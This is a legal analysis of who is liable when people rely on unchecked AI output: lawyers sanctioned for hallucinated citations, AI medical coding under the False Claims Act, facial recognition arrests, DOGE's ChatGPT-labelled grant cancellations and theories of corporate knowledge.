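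The judge is both accuser and fact-finder, but this matters less when the only question is whether a cited case exists, since anyone can look it up. A bad-faith test gives the judge more to decide, because she must also assess whether the lawyer is telling the truth, but it stops her from punishing a lawyer merely because she disagrees with him.

Rodriguez's draft amendment does not separate these situations. It would end the 21-day escape only for "non-existent legal authorities", but it would apply the objective standard to anything a judge can raise under Rule 11, including an ambitious argument or a doubtful allegation of fact. Limiting the objective standard to nonexistent cases and invented quotations would be safer. Judges could then fine a lawyer like David Schwartz for failing to look up three cases, without gaining a new power to punish unpopular arguments.

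Few lawyers would be affected. Most circuits already use an objective standard. Judges within the Second Circuit apply a stricter test, but they still sanctioned lawyers in at least six of Rodriguez's cases, and the test has mainly spared a few people whom a judge believed.

The 21-day period is harder to defend for fake cases. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who finds fake cases in a brief by her opponent, Hal. If she wants sanctions, she must warn him and wait. Hal withdraws the citations, pays nothing and cites fake cases again in his next brief. Hillary could instead expose the fakes in her own brief, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*, but she would lose her chance to recover the cost of finding them. Letting judges award her fees on their own initiative would remove most of that problem, even if the 21-day period stayed.

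### Whether the penalties deter anyone

Elrod wrote that the problem of invented citations is "getting worse—not better", and Bush said that smaller fines had plainly been inadequate. Both had in mind Damien Charlotin's growing database or the stream of similar rulings. On 18 February 2026, Elrod counted 239 cases in the database involving lawyers in the United States. The database's total of 1,502 on 29 May is not comparable, because it also includes other countries, people representing themselves and a few judges.

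Neither count shows what share of AI-assisted filings contain fake citations. If lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted briefs as the year before and judges caught twice as many fakes, the rate of detected fakes would have fallen by 60%. Judges are also looking harder than they did in 2023, but the database still misses every fake that nobody noticed. The count could therefore rise whether fines work fairly well or not at all.

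The size of the fines is easier to measure. Rodriguez lists 31 cases in which a judge imposed or recommended a fine, and the median total is $2,000. Suppose again that looking up 20 citations costs a lawyer $500 of her time. If each citation has a 17% chance of being fake, the brief almost certainly contains at least one fake, and a $2,000 fine makes checking worthwhile if her chance of being caught is above about one in four. If each has a 1% chance, the brief has only an 18% chance of containing a fake. Even if a fake is certain to be caught, her expected fine is then about $360, which is less than the $500 cost of checking. As tools improve, fines of this size give a purely selfish lawyer less reason to check.

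Courts have also ordered some lawyers to pay the other side's legal fees. UIC Law Library describes one order for more than $47,000 and a public reprimand. A lawyer may fear a referral to her state bar, or an embarrassing headline, more than a fine of a few thousand dollars. Bush's $15,000 fines would also be a stronger deterrent if other courts copied them, although the judges who heard *LNU* three months later did not.

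Repeat offenders are the clearest evidence that penalties sometimes fail. A Tennessee federal court suspended Irion for five years for lying to it while he was still briefing the *Whiting* appeals. An Indiana lawyer filed briefs with AI-generated fake citations on three occasions before a judge fined him $6,000. These examples make deterrence look less effective than it is, because a lawyer who pays a fine and then checks everything does not appear in the reports again.

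Arleesha Wilson, an Ohio lawyer, received the largest fine on Rodriguez's list. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing, she offered three other cases before admitting that she had used AI. The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing the following March.

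On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Wilson indefinitely, only partly because of the fake citations. The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, and almost all of the more than $647,000 she owed came from a $625,000 malpractice judgment over a roofing dispute. Her case therefore doesn't show that other lawyers would lose their licence for four fake citations alone. But the suspension prevents her from signing more briefs, which the unpaid fine did not do.

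## False claims, police work and government decisions

A fake citation mostly harms people who are already in a lawsuit, and a judge can strike it and make the lawyer pay. Unchecked AI output can also lead Medicare to overpay, police to jail the wrong person or an agency to cancel a scholar's grant. The legal consequences vary widely depending on who made the mistake and what the person harmed is asking for.

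### Claims for public money

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money must pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A person acts knowingly if she knows that the information is false, or acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government need not prove that she specifically intended to defraud it, but negligence is not enough.

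In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that scienter, the guilty knowledge the False Claims Act requires, depends on what defendants thought when they submitted their claims, not on an interpretation their lawyers could defend afterwards. Medicare and Medicaid limited what they paid for many drugs to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Whistleblowers accused two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, of reporting their full retail prices when many customers paid much less. The justices rejected the Seventh Circuit's view that the chains should win because somebody could reasonably read the phrase to mean the retail price, whatever the chains believed.

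The Court's account of deliberate ignorance is easier to meet than the criminal test for willful blindness. It covers someone who is aware of a substantial risk that her statement is false and intentionally avoids checking, whereas *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability. A user who thinks an AI answer has a 17% chance of being wrong, and intentionally avoids checking it, might therefore be deliberately ignorant under the Act. However, the government rarely needs to prove that she avoided checking, because reckless disregard is enough. The justices did not decide whether a person is reckless under the Act if she misses a risk so obvious that she should have known of it.

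These rules are likely to be applied to AI in medical coding. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member. Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* explains that the amount is higher for sicker members, which makes diagnosis codes valuable. An AI tool that reads patients' charts and proposes codes might code a stroke from ten years ago as a new one.

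Suppose a clinic submits 10,000 such codes a year without opening the charts, and an audit of 200 finds that 30 have no support. The manager who reads the audit can expect about 1,500 false codes over the year. If she keeps submitting codes unchecked, she is reckless. If she cancels the next audit to avoid seeing another bad result, she is deliberately ignorant as well. At $2,000 of extra payment per false code, the government loses $3 million and can recover $9 million before penalties. Paying someone $10 a chart to check all 10,000 would have cost $100,000, so skipping the check is hard to justify.

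A manager who never ordered an audit because she believed the vendor's promise of 99% accuracy may be negligent, but under *SuperValu* her honest belief is a good defence unless courts decide that an obvious risk is enough for liability. Clinics therefore have an incentive not to audit, since an audit can create the knowledge that makes them liable. A manager who skips audits for that reason already suspects what they would find, which is close to the definition of deliberate ignorance, but the government may struggle to prove her reason.

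No court seems to have ruled yet on what a company knew when it submitted AI-generated codes unchecked. Rose (2025), a health care lawyer, describes the nearest case, a multimillion-dollar settlement over a medical records system that added pre-programmed text about a procedure without any input from the treating doctor. Rose treats it as a warning about AI, but the comparison is imperfect. Whoever wrote that text and chose when it would appear knew what the records would say, while a clinic that uses a generative model doesn't know in advance which charts the model will misread.

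Other recent settlements concern diagnosis codes more generally. Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* suggests the case may foreshadow closer attention to data analytics and AI tools. Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million after the Justice Department accused it of failing to withdraw inaccurate codes and falsely certifying its data, according to ICD10monitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. A clinic that discovers its tool's errors only after billing could face a similar accusation, because the Act also covers knowingly avoiding repayment to the government. Companies that settle avoid a ruling on what they knew, so these settlements don't establish how much checking an AI coding tool needs.

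### Arrests on a facial recognition match

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored photographs and returns those that most resemble it. A large database will usually contain someone who looks similar, even if the person in the image is not in it.

To get an arrest warrant, an American police officer must give a judge a sworn statement, called an affidavit, with enough evidence to establish probable cause. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court let defendants challenge an affidavit by showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. If the affidavit does not establish probable cause without that statement, the warrant is invalid. A negligent or innocent mistake does not invalidate it. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) explains that lower courts have extended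 this reasoning to important facts that an officer left out. People can also sue for damages on the same grounds.

Under the Third Circuit's *Wilson v. Russo* (2000), an officer makes a statement recklessly if he seriously doubted it or had obvious reasons to doubt it. He leaves out a fact recklessly if any reasonable person would have known that the judge would want to hear it, which is nearly an objective standard. In that case, an officer had not told the judge that robbery victims described a man several inches taller than the suspect. The court thought a jury could find this omission reckless, but one victim had firmly identified the suspect from a photograph, so there was still probable cause even with the height descriptions added.

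An officer's failure to investigate is harder to challenge. Once he has probable cause, courts generally do not require him to look for evidence that the suspect is innocent, though he may not ignore any he already has. Relying on an unchecked match therefore amounts to reckless disregard mainly when the officer overstates its strength or already knows facts that give him obvious reason to doubt it.

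In the case of Randal Reid, a Louisiana detective named Bartholomew seems to have made a facial recognition match sound stronger than it was. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, software matched Reid to a suspect on a shop's surveillance video, and Bartholomew's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source". Investigators had no supporting evidence and did not check where Reid had been. Phone records later showed he was in Georgia. Bartholomew may have sincerely believed the match, but he knew his source was a computer program, and he kept the judge from asking how reliable it was.

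A Baton Rouge detective then used the identification to get a second warrant. If he thought Bartholomew had properly identified Reid, he was more like David Schwartz in *Cohen*, who cited fake cases because he thought a respected lawyer had found them. Reid's case ended in a $200,000 settlement, so no court decided what either detective knew.

Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit was less successful. After a carjacking, Detroit police ran video from a gas station through facial recognition software and put an old photograph of Woodruff in a photo lineup, and the victim picked her. Police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant and held her for ten hours, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. On 5 August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Michigan Public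 (2025) reported that she did so because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that police lacked probable cause, and because the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. The lawyer said he planned to appeal.

A lineup of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software picks people who resemble the culprit, and a witness is more likely to mistake a lookalike for the culprit. Suppose a match has a 10% chance of being right, and a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance that police have the right person to 47%. If she would pick a close lookalike 60% of the time, it raises the chance only to 13%. Her choice is therefore a poor way to verify the match, because verification requires a source independent of the AI system. But an officer who doesn't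 realise this may sincerely think he has verified the match.

Robert Dillon's lawsuit makes the stronger claim that police concealed facts they knew. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. According to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked the photo of Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, from a lineup, and police arrested him in August 2024.

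The ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that a search of licence plate records found no sign of his car near the restaurant. If so, a court must add those facts to the application and ask whether the match and the lineup still establish probable cause. Dillon sued the city, two officers and two sheriffs on 10 June 2026 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* (2026).

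Dillon's claim is stronger than Woodruff's partly because the police in his case searched for his car and so had a result to disclose. Officers who make no search have no result to omit, so a police department, like a clinic deciding whether to audit its codes, can reduce its legal risk by learning less. Courts could weaken that incentive by refusing to accept a match, plus a lineup built around it, as probable cause. Officers would then need independent evidence to get a warrant.

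An officer who lacked probable cause may still avoid paying damages because of qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated a clearly established right. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court said it covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". An officer who told the judge everything loses immunity only if no reasonably competent officer would have thought the affidavit established probable cause. Courts generally deny immunity to an officer who knowingly or recklessly misled the judge about something important, so the *Franks* test often also determines whether the officer is immune.

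Evidence that an officer knew the software's limits can also help defeat immunity. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint by Killinger, a man Reno police arrested after a false match. According to the complaint, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration and that he had none. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026) notes that Clearview, a developer of facial recognition software, tells police to treat its results as leads that need independent corroboration. An officer who has read that instruction may still believe he has the right man, but he will struggle to argue that he thought a match alone was enough.

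Immunity does not apply when a defendant asks a criminal court to exclude evidence. In its *State v. Tolbert Brief*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argues that a judge was right to exclude evidence from a search based on facial recognition, because a detective intentionally or recklessly made false statements to obtain the warrant. Excluding evidence does little for someone like Reid, against whom there was no evidence to exclude.

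### The grants that ChatGPT labelled

Government agencies also make decisions that no judge approves in advance. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded the grants, but Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose which ones to cancel. Judge McMahon's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), from the federal district court in Manhattan, describes how they chose.

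President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated grants for that connection. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave it short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

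The words "relate at all" made it easy for ChatGPT to answer yes. It labelled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI because the work would celebrate the culture of the period. It also labelled a project to digitise old Boston Pops concerts as DEI because sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. The wording of the question is enough to explain many of the answers, although it is possible, as McMahon suggested, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to cancel grants.

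Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the final lists. He asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent the termination letters under McDonald's name.

The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She held that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" because DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted its answers. The government could not point to any case where Fox had reviewed a DEI label, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

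This ruling is about attribution, the legal rule by which one person's or system's act counts as another's. McMahon treated the labels as the government's own because Fox had used them to make the government's decision. She did not ask whether he knew, suspected or should have known that they were unreliable.

Purpose still mattered to the free speech claim, because McMahon had to find that the government ended grants for the views it thought they expressed. She relied on the government's admissions and on spreadsheets that listed a "DEI Rationale" for each grant. She found that 1,057 grants ended on that basis alone, and that the government had also targeted grants for their association with the Biden administration. Motive mattered much less to the discrimination claim, because the government had expressly sorted grants by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. It did not matter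 at all to the question of authority, because Congress had given power over the grants to the NEH's chairperson, so DOGE could not cancel them whatever its reasons.

Checking the labels would not have made the cancellations lawful. If Fox had read every application and corrected every wrong label, the list would have been more accurate, but the grants on it would still have been canceled for their viewpoints. McMahon compared the government's excuse to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for fake citations. The comparison is right that both are responsible for the AI output they used. But the government's main fault was using the question it asked the AI to decide who lost funding, rather than failing to check the answers, as the lawyers did.

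The grantees had also argued that the government acted arbitrarily. That claim is closer to an accusation of negligence, because it concerns whether an agency examined the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation. McMahon declined to exercise jurisdiction over it, so her ruling doesn't settle how carefully an agency must check AI output when pursuing a lawful goal.

It also does not settle what happens when an AI system discriminates in ways nobody requested. Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay". He also testified that ChatGPT was right to label a documentary about a massacre of Black people as DEI, because it focused on "a singular race". By contrast, if an agency asked a neutral question and the system quietly favoured one group, plaintiffs would usually have to prove that the agency had a discriminatory purpose, which attributing the output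 to the agency would not do.

Fox's question was useful evidence because it recorded in his own words what he was looking for. The government had first produced only 27 documents to explain the cancellations, and none revealed the use of ChatGPT. McMahon had to order it to produce more. Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* warns companies that their own prompts and outputs could become evidence. An engineer who asks an AI system to hide the reference numbers leaves a written record of that request, whereas her reason for not opening a file may never be recorded.

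McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case is before the Second Circuit.

### Why the rules differ

| Setting | Required state of mind | What nobody checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare claims | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | The charts, in the example of the clinic | Up to triple damages, plus penalties; apparently no ruling yet on unchecked AI codes |
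| Arrest warrants | Knowledge or reckless disregard, for a false or missing statement | Reid's whereabouts | $200,000 settlement for Reid; Woodruff's claim dismissed; Dillon suing |
| NEH grants | None for attribution; purpose for the speech claim | The grant applications | Cancellations withdrawn by court order; government appealing |

Suppose someone knows an AI tool is wrong one time in five and signs its output unchecked. If she is billing Medicare, that knowledge may be enough to make her liable. If she is a police officer applying for a warrant, the phrase "reckless disregard" applies again, but the person she arrests must also show that the error made a difference to probable cause. If her agency is cancelling grants because of their viewpoints, her opinion of the tool doesn't matter.

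Some of this follows from what the court can order. The grantees wanted their grants back, and a court can reasonably undo an unlawful decision without proof that any official was dishonest. Fox was a defendant only in his official capacity, so he did not face personal damages or need qualified immunity. There is more reason to require proof of fault when a court can award triple damages or enter a judgment against an individual officer.

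But this does not explain why the law protects Medicare's money better than Woodruff's liberty. The usual argument for immunity, that officers who fear lawsuits will hesitate when they need to act quickly, is a good reason to protect an officer making a sudden decision on the street but a weak one to protect a detective writing an affidavit at a desk. A detective with a match and no other evidence usually has time to find out whether the suspect was in the state. In *Malley*, the Supreme Court thought it desirable that the risk of damages might make officers reflect before asking for a warrant.

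## Supervisors and companies: whose knowledge counts

In a company, one person often signs a document while someone else knows what is wrong with it. Suppose the footbridge engineer's assistant noticed the odd reference number and told nobody, and her manager had cut checking time from the project's budget. The engineer might be honestly mistaken, while others in the firm knew or suspected more. A court may have to decide what the manager herself did wrong, and whether to attribute the employees' knowledge to the firm.

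### The supervisor's own duty

A supervisor can be at fault even if she never saw the false output. Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 requires a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people she supervises follow the rules, which is a negligence standard. But it makes her responsible for a subordinate's violation only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, so a supervisor who avoided the facts is easier to discipline for failing to make reasonable efforts than for the subordinate's violation.

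Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes an apparently rare case in which Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, sanctioned Lenden Webb primarily for failing to oversee another lawyer at his firm, who had filed fabricated citations.

Supervision often fails because everyone thinks somebody else is checking. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* recounts an Illinois case, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), in which a partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She told the court she had known that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did review it, but said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. If three people each independently catch 80% of fake citations, fewer than 1% get through, but all of them get through if each person leaves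 the job to the other two. Leaving the job to others is only poor management unless one of them suspected a fake.

Judges often impose different penalties on lawyers involved in the same filing. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who took responsibility for the faulty filing had to pay $5,000 and two colleagues had to pay $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). One of the colleagues also had to describe his firm's procedures for avoiding a repeat. *Louisiana Atty Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Filing* (Perez, 2026) reports a $1,000 fine for the lawyer who had used AI to draft a brief and no penalty for his three co-counsel.

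Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, the lawyer who represents a client alongside colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

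Receiving a brief late is a reason to penalize local counsel less, but it is not much of an excuse, since he can refuse to file a brief he has had no time to read. It is also weak evidence of willful blindness, because a late brief gives him more reason to suspect haste than invented cases. Peter LoDuca, who filed Steven Schwartz's work in *Mata*, was in a similar position until he ignored the warnings and lied to the judge.

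### What the employer answers for

If the engineer was careless, her firm will usually have to pay damages too, whatever its managers knew, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. American criminal law has a similar rule. Under *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company is treated as having the knowledge and purposes of an agent who acts within her authority. The agent must also be acting at least partly for the company's benefit, as Elliott explains in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. One willfully blind project manager can therefore be enough to convict the company.

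English courts have traditionally been stricter. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, describes them as looking for the company's "directing mind and will", which would usually exclude a junior engineer.

Attributing an employee's knowledge to a company does not mean attributing it to the employee's colleagues. In *Mata*, Castel assessed each lawyer's knowledge and conduct separately, so he did not attribute Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* to LoDuca. The lawyers had compared themselves to an associate in an earlier case, *Braun v. Fu*. That associate had signed a false complaint after relying on the client's sworn statement, a partner's communications and the firm's files. Castel rejected the comparison because nothing suggested that the associate had reason to be suspicious.

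The firm in *Mata* was nevertheless jointly liable for the $5,000 penalty. Rule 11 makes a firm responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, so Castel did not have to decide what the firm knew. It makes sense to base personal blame on what each person thought, and to make the firm pay because it can fix the conditions that led to the mistake. The firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, later expanded its research subscription and arranged training on AI.

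A Delaware state court has now accepted that a firm's precautions can be exceptional circumstances. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief with fabricated quotations and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. Will (2026) replied that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, much less to an AI program, and ordered the firm to explain its policies and training.

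According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the judge fined Rollo $2,500 in November and spared the firm. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. But Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and he had used a tool he was testing, which the firm had not approved for general use. The ruling seems generous to the firm, because the policy and training show that it took care but not that anybody checked whether its lawyers followed the policy. Rollo was the person best placed to check, and he broke the policy himself.

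Other firms have avoided sanctions by making amends. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* describes a bankruptcy judge who reprimanded a lawyer but did not sanction the lawyer's firm, Gordon Rees, which had voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees. That is far more than most fines judges have imposed.

### Adding up what employees know

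Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. Suppose one person at the engineer's firm knows that a laboratory closed in March, and another knows that the footbridge report cites a test done there in June. These facts prove that the test record is false, but nobody has connected them. The collective knowledge doctrine still treats the firm as knowing that the record is false.

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in a single visit, using several checks for less than $10,000 each, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this made it a criminal for negligently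 running a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into components and that a company knows the sum of those components.

The bank had a good point. Elliott imagines an employee at a tax preparation firm who files a return without knowing that it contains false information, while a colleague who does know is out sick. Adding up their knowledge would make the firm guilty of knowingly filing a false return, even though nobody there did anything wrong.

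In 1997, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the case had been misunderstood. In their view, the First Circuit and the earlier courts it followed had implicitly required willful blindness before they would combine employees' knowledge. They relied on evidence that some tellers may have known they were breaking the law. The facts support their argument more than Elliott's summary suggests. Elliott describes the customer as using a different teller for each transaction, but the First Circuit's opinion describes him as presenting the checks together to a single teller, who could therefore see the total. If she also knew the reporting rule, the bank knew through her, and the jury did not need to combine what different employees knew.

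Elliott objects that Hagemann and Grinstein's theory is contradictory because the company would have to avoid knowledge it already had through its employees collectively. But this is a contradiction only if one accepts that a company knows whatever its employees collectively know. Otherwise, a court can ask whether somebody kept the facts apart because of what they would show together. If a director forbids the site team to talk to the records team for that reason, he is willfully blind, and his state of mind counts as the company's.

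A more serious difficulty is that a company can be organised so that crimes happen without anyone deciding to commit them. Elliott would therefore ask whether the company's controls could take in the information the law required. The bank's controls reacted only to single transactions above $10,000, so they could not detect a customer who split a larger sum. The tax preparer would escape blame if the lapse was contrary to both its policies and how it usually applied them.

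This is a good test of whether a bank has met a specific duty to report. But it measures how well the company designed its controls, and designing them poorly is close to negligence, which is what the bank complained it had been convicted for. A legislature could make inadequate controls a crime, as long as it did not call them knowledge.

Adding up employees' knowledge also has limited use in cases about hallucinations. If one employee knows that an AI tool sometimes invents records, and another knows that the footbridge report came from that tool, together they know only of a risk that the report contains invented records. In the closed laboratory example, by contrast, the two facts together prove that a particular record is false.

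### Avoidance or poor management

A manager who never asks whether her staff use AI is usually a poor manager, not a willfully blind one. Posner's point about the landlord, that a lack of curiosity is not avoidance, applies to her too. Even if she is sure that they use it, she still doesn't know whether a particular record is false. The case for willful blindness is stronger if the last three reports contained invented records and she tells the staff never to mention AI to her again.

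Sometimes, though, the relevant fact is the use of AI itself. The Ninth Circuit ordered every lawyer at Mike Sethi's firm to state in each filing whether anyone had used AI. If a lawyer there strongly suspected that a colleague had used it, deliberately avoided asking, and then declared that nobody had, that lawyer would be willfully blind even if every citation was correct.

A firm that buys an AI tool but does not pay to have its output checked is usually negligent, or reckless if its managers knew the danger and wanted to save money. As with the engineer who dropped her office's checks, the firm comes close to willful blindness only if its managers expected a check to find false outputs and did not want to know.

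In Perrier's example, a data scientist on a drug trial notices an anomaly that suggests a serious side effect. A simple statistical test would settle the matter, but her manager fears losing approval for the drug and tells her to keep to the original analysis plan. A court would still have to find that the manager thought the side effect highly probable, but his refusal to run the test is clearly avoidance. If he had refused because the test cost too much, recklessness would be the better description.

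Nominal review, in which a person approves AI outputs without a real chance to check them, is mostly the fault of whoever sets the pace. If a reviewer approves 300 outputs an hour and opening a source takes two minutes, she can check at most 30 of them, so at least 270 go out unchecked. She is not avoiding knowledge when she lacks the time to check, but she may be if she skips checking an output because it looks false.

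Her manager can do the same division. He knows that most outputs go out unchecked, which can make him reckless if errors are common and the harm is serious. If 1% of outputs are false, she will see about 24 false ones in an eight-hour day, so a month without a rejection is strong evidence that the review does not work. He is also lying if he tells customers that a person verifies every output.

### Perrier's measure of what a company could know

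AI also makes it easier for a company to find things out. A search tool with access to all the company's documents might connect the closed laboratory to the June test in seconds. Perrier argues that a company's databases, search tools and language models are part of its mind. This argument builds on the work of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. On this view, what a company knows depends on how quickly and reliably it can establish a fact.

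Perrier gives each available method of checking a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + time ÷ reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The reference time depends on the context. A company's score for a fact is the score of its best method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold. Perrier then adapts this to the law's categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough check, and constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known, if it could have run one. It is willfully blind if it deliberately declined to run a reliable check that took very little effort, or arranged its systems so that the check would not run. Perrier's examples include disabling a search index and filtering out alerts.

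Suppose the engineer's firm can search a register of laboratory records or send someone to the laboratory's archive. The reference time is one minute, the threshold is 0.7, and 1% of the records the AI system cites are fake.

| Method | Time | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the register | 6 seconds | 2% | 0.89 |
| Visit the archive | 2 hours | 0% | 0.01 |
| Approve every record unread | 1 second | 1% | 0.97 |

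The register search passes easily. If a manager switched it off because it kept finding fake records, Perrier's definition would fit her well, and the firm's logs could show how little effort the search took and who had disabled it. Courts usually have weaker evidence of why someone did not open a file.

The other rows show problems with the measure. The archive visit scores almost nothing, though two hours is very little time to spend on a footbridge, so the score depends heavily on the reference time. Approving everything unread gets the best score because 99% of the records are genuine. Perrier also wants to test whether a method's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but approving everything with 99% confidence would pass that test too. The measure needs a separate figure for how many fakes a check misses.

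A stranger consequence of Perrier's formula for combining errors is that adding a checker can stop a firm from counting as knowing. The formula multiplies together the chances that retrieval, generation and verification each go right. An AI answer with a 17% error rate scores at most 0.83. If the firm adds a checker that is right 84% of the time, the score falls to 0.83 × 0.84, or just under 0.7, which is too low for the firm to count as knowing. Multiplication makes sense for steps that must all succeed, such as finding a document and then reading it correctly, but a checker is there to catch earlier mistakes. If this one catches 84% of the false answers, fewer than 3% of all answers are false and unnoticed. Perrier acknowledges that the formula assumes independent errors, which is unlikely if the same model writes and checks the answer.

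The model is also hard to apply when nobody knows how reliable the check is. Perrier would have companies test the check and use a cautious upper estimate of its error rate. If a check makes two mistakes in 100 trials, one standard formula gives an upper estimate of about 14% at 95% confidence. If it makes none in 15 trials, the estimate is about 32%, which is too high for the check to reach the threshold, however fast it is. An excellent check may therefore fail because it has been tested too little.

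Perrier suggests that using a high-stakes system without any testing is evidence of recklessness, which seems right. Perrier also treats refusing to run simple tests as evidence of willful blindness, but that goes too far unless someone already suspected what the tests would show. A company that does not know whether a check works has not refused a check it knew to be reliable.

The score doesn't account for suspicion. The register search scores 0.89 whether the record looks suspicious or nobody has any reason to doubt it. Perrier's discussion of willful blindness requires awareness of a high probability, and the drug-trial example includes a warning, but the formula measures only how easy it would be to find out. A court that relied on the score alone could find a company willfully blind to almost anything in its searchable files.

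Perrier tested the model on two imaginary companies with 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. In one task, ModernCorp's AI search found the answer in about two seconds and scored 0.83. LegacyCorp's keyword search also found it, in about six seconds, but scored 0.63, which was below the threshold. LegacyCorp therefore counts as not knowing something it has just correctly looked up, which is odd. The scores imply a reference time of ten seconds, and with one minute instead, LegacyCorp would have scored 0.91. Perrier calls these toy simulations, and they illustrate the formula but do not show that its thresholds match any legal standard.

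### Whether good monitoring should count against a company

LegacyCorp's search missed the euphemisms in two of the four tasks and scored zero, so under Perrier's model it did not know those facts. ModernCorp knew them because it had bought better tools. One objection is that this standard punishes companies for building good monitoring, so a cynical director would keep the keyword search.

Perrier answers that a company can also be at fault for having poor tools. If a bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering to save money, while its competitors use much better ones, it ought to have known what a better system would have found. This argument works for negligence, but not for crimes that require knowledge. The bank with the old system has at worst been careless, while a competitor that ignores alerts from its better system may be guilty of such a crime.

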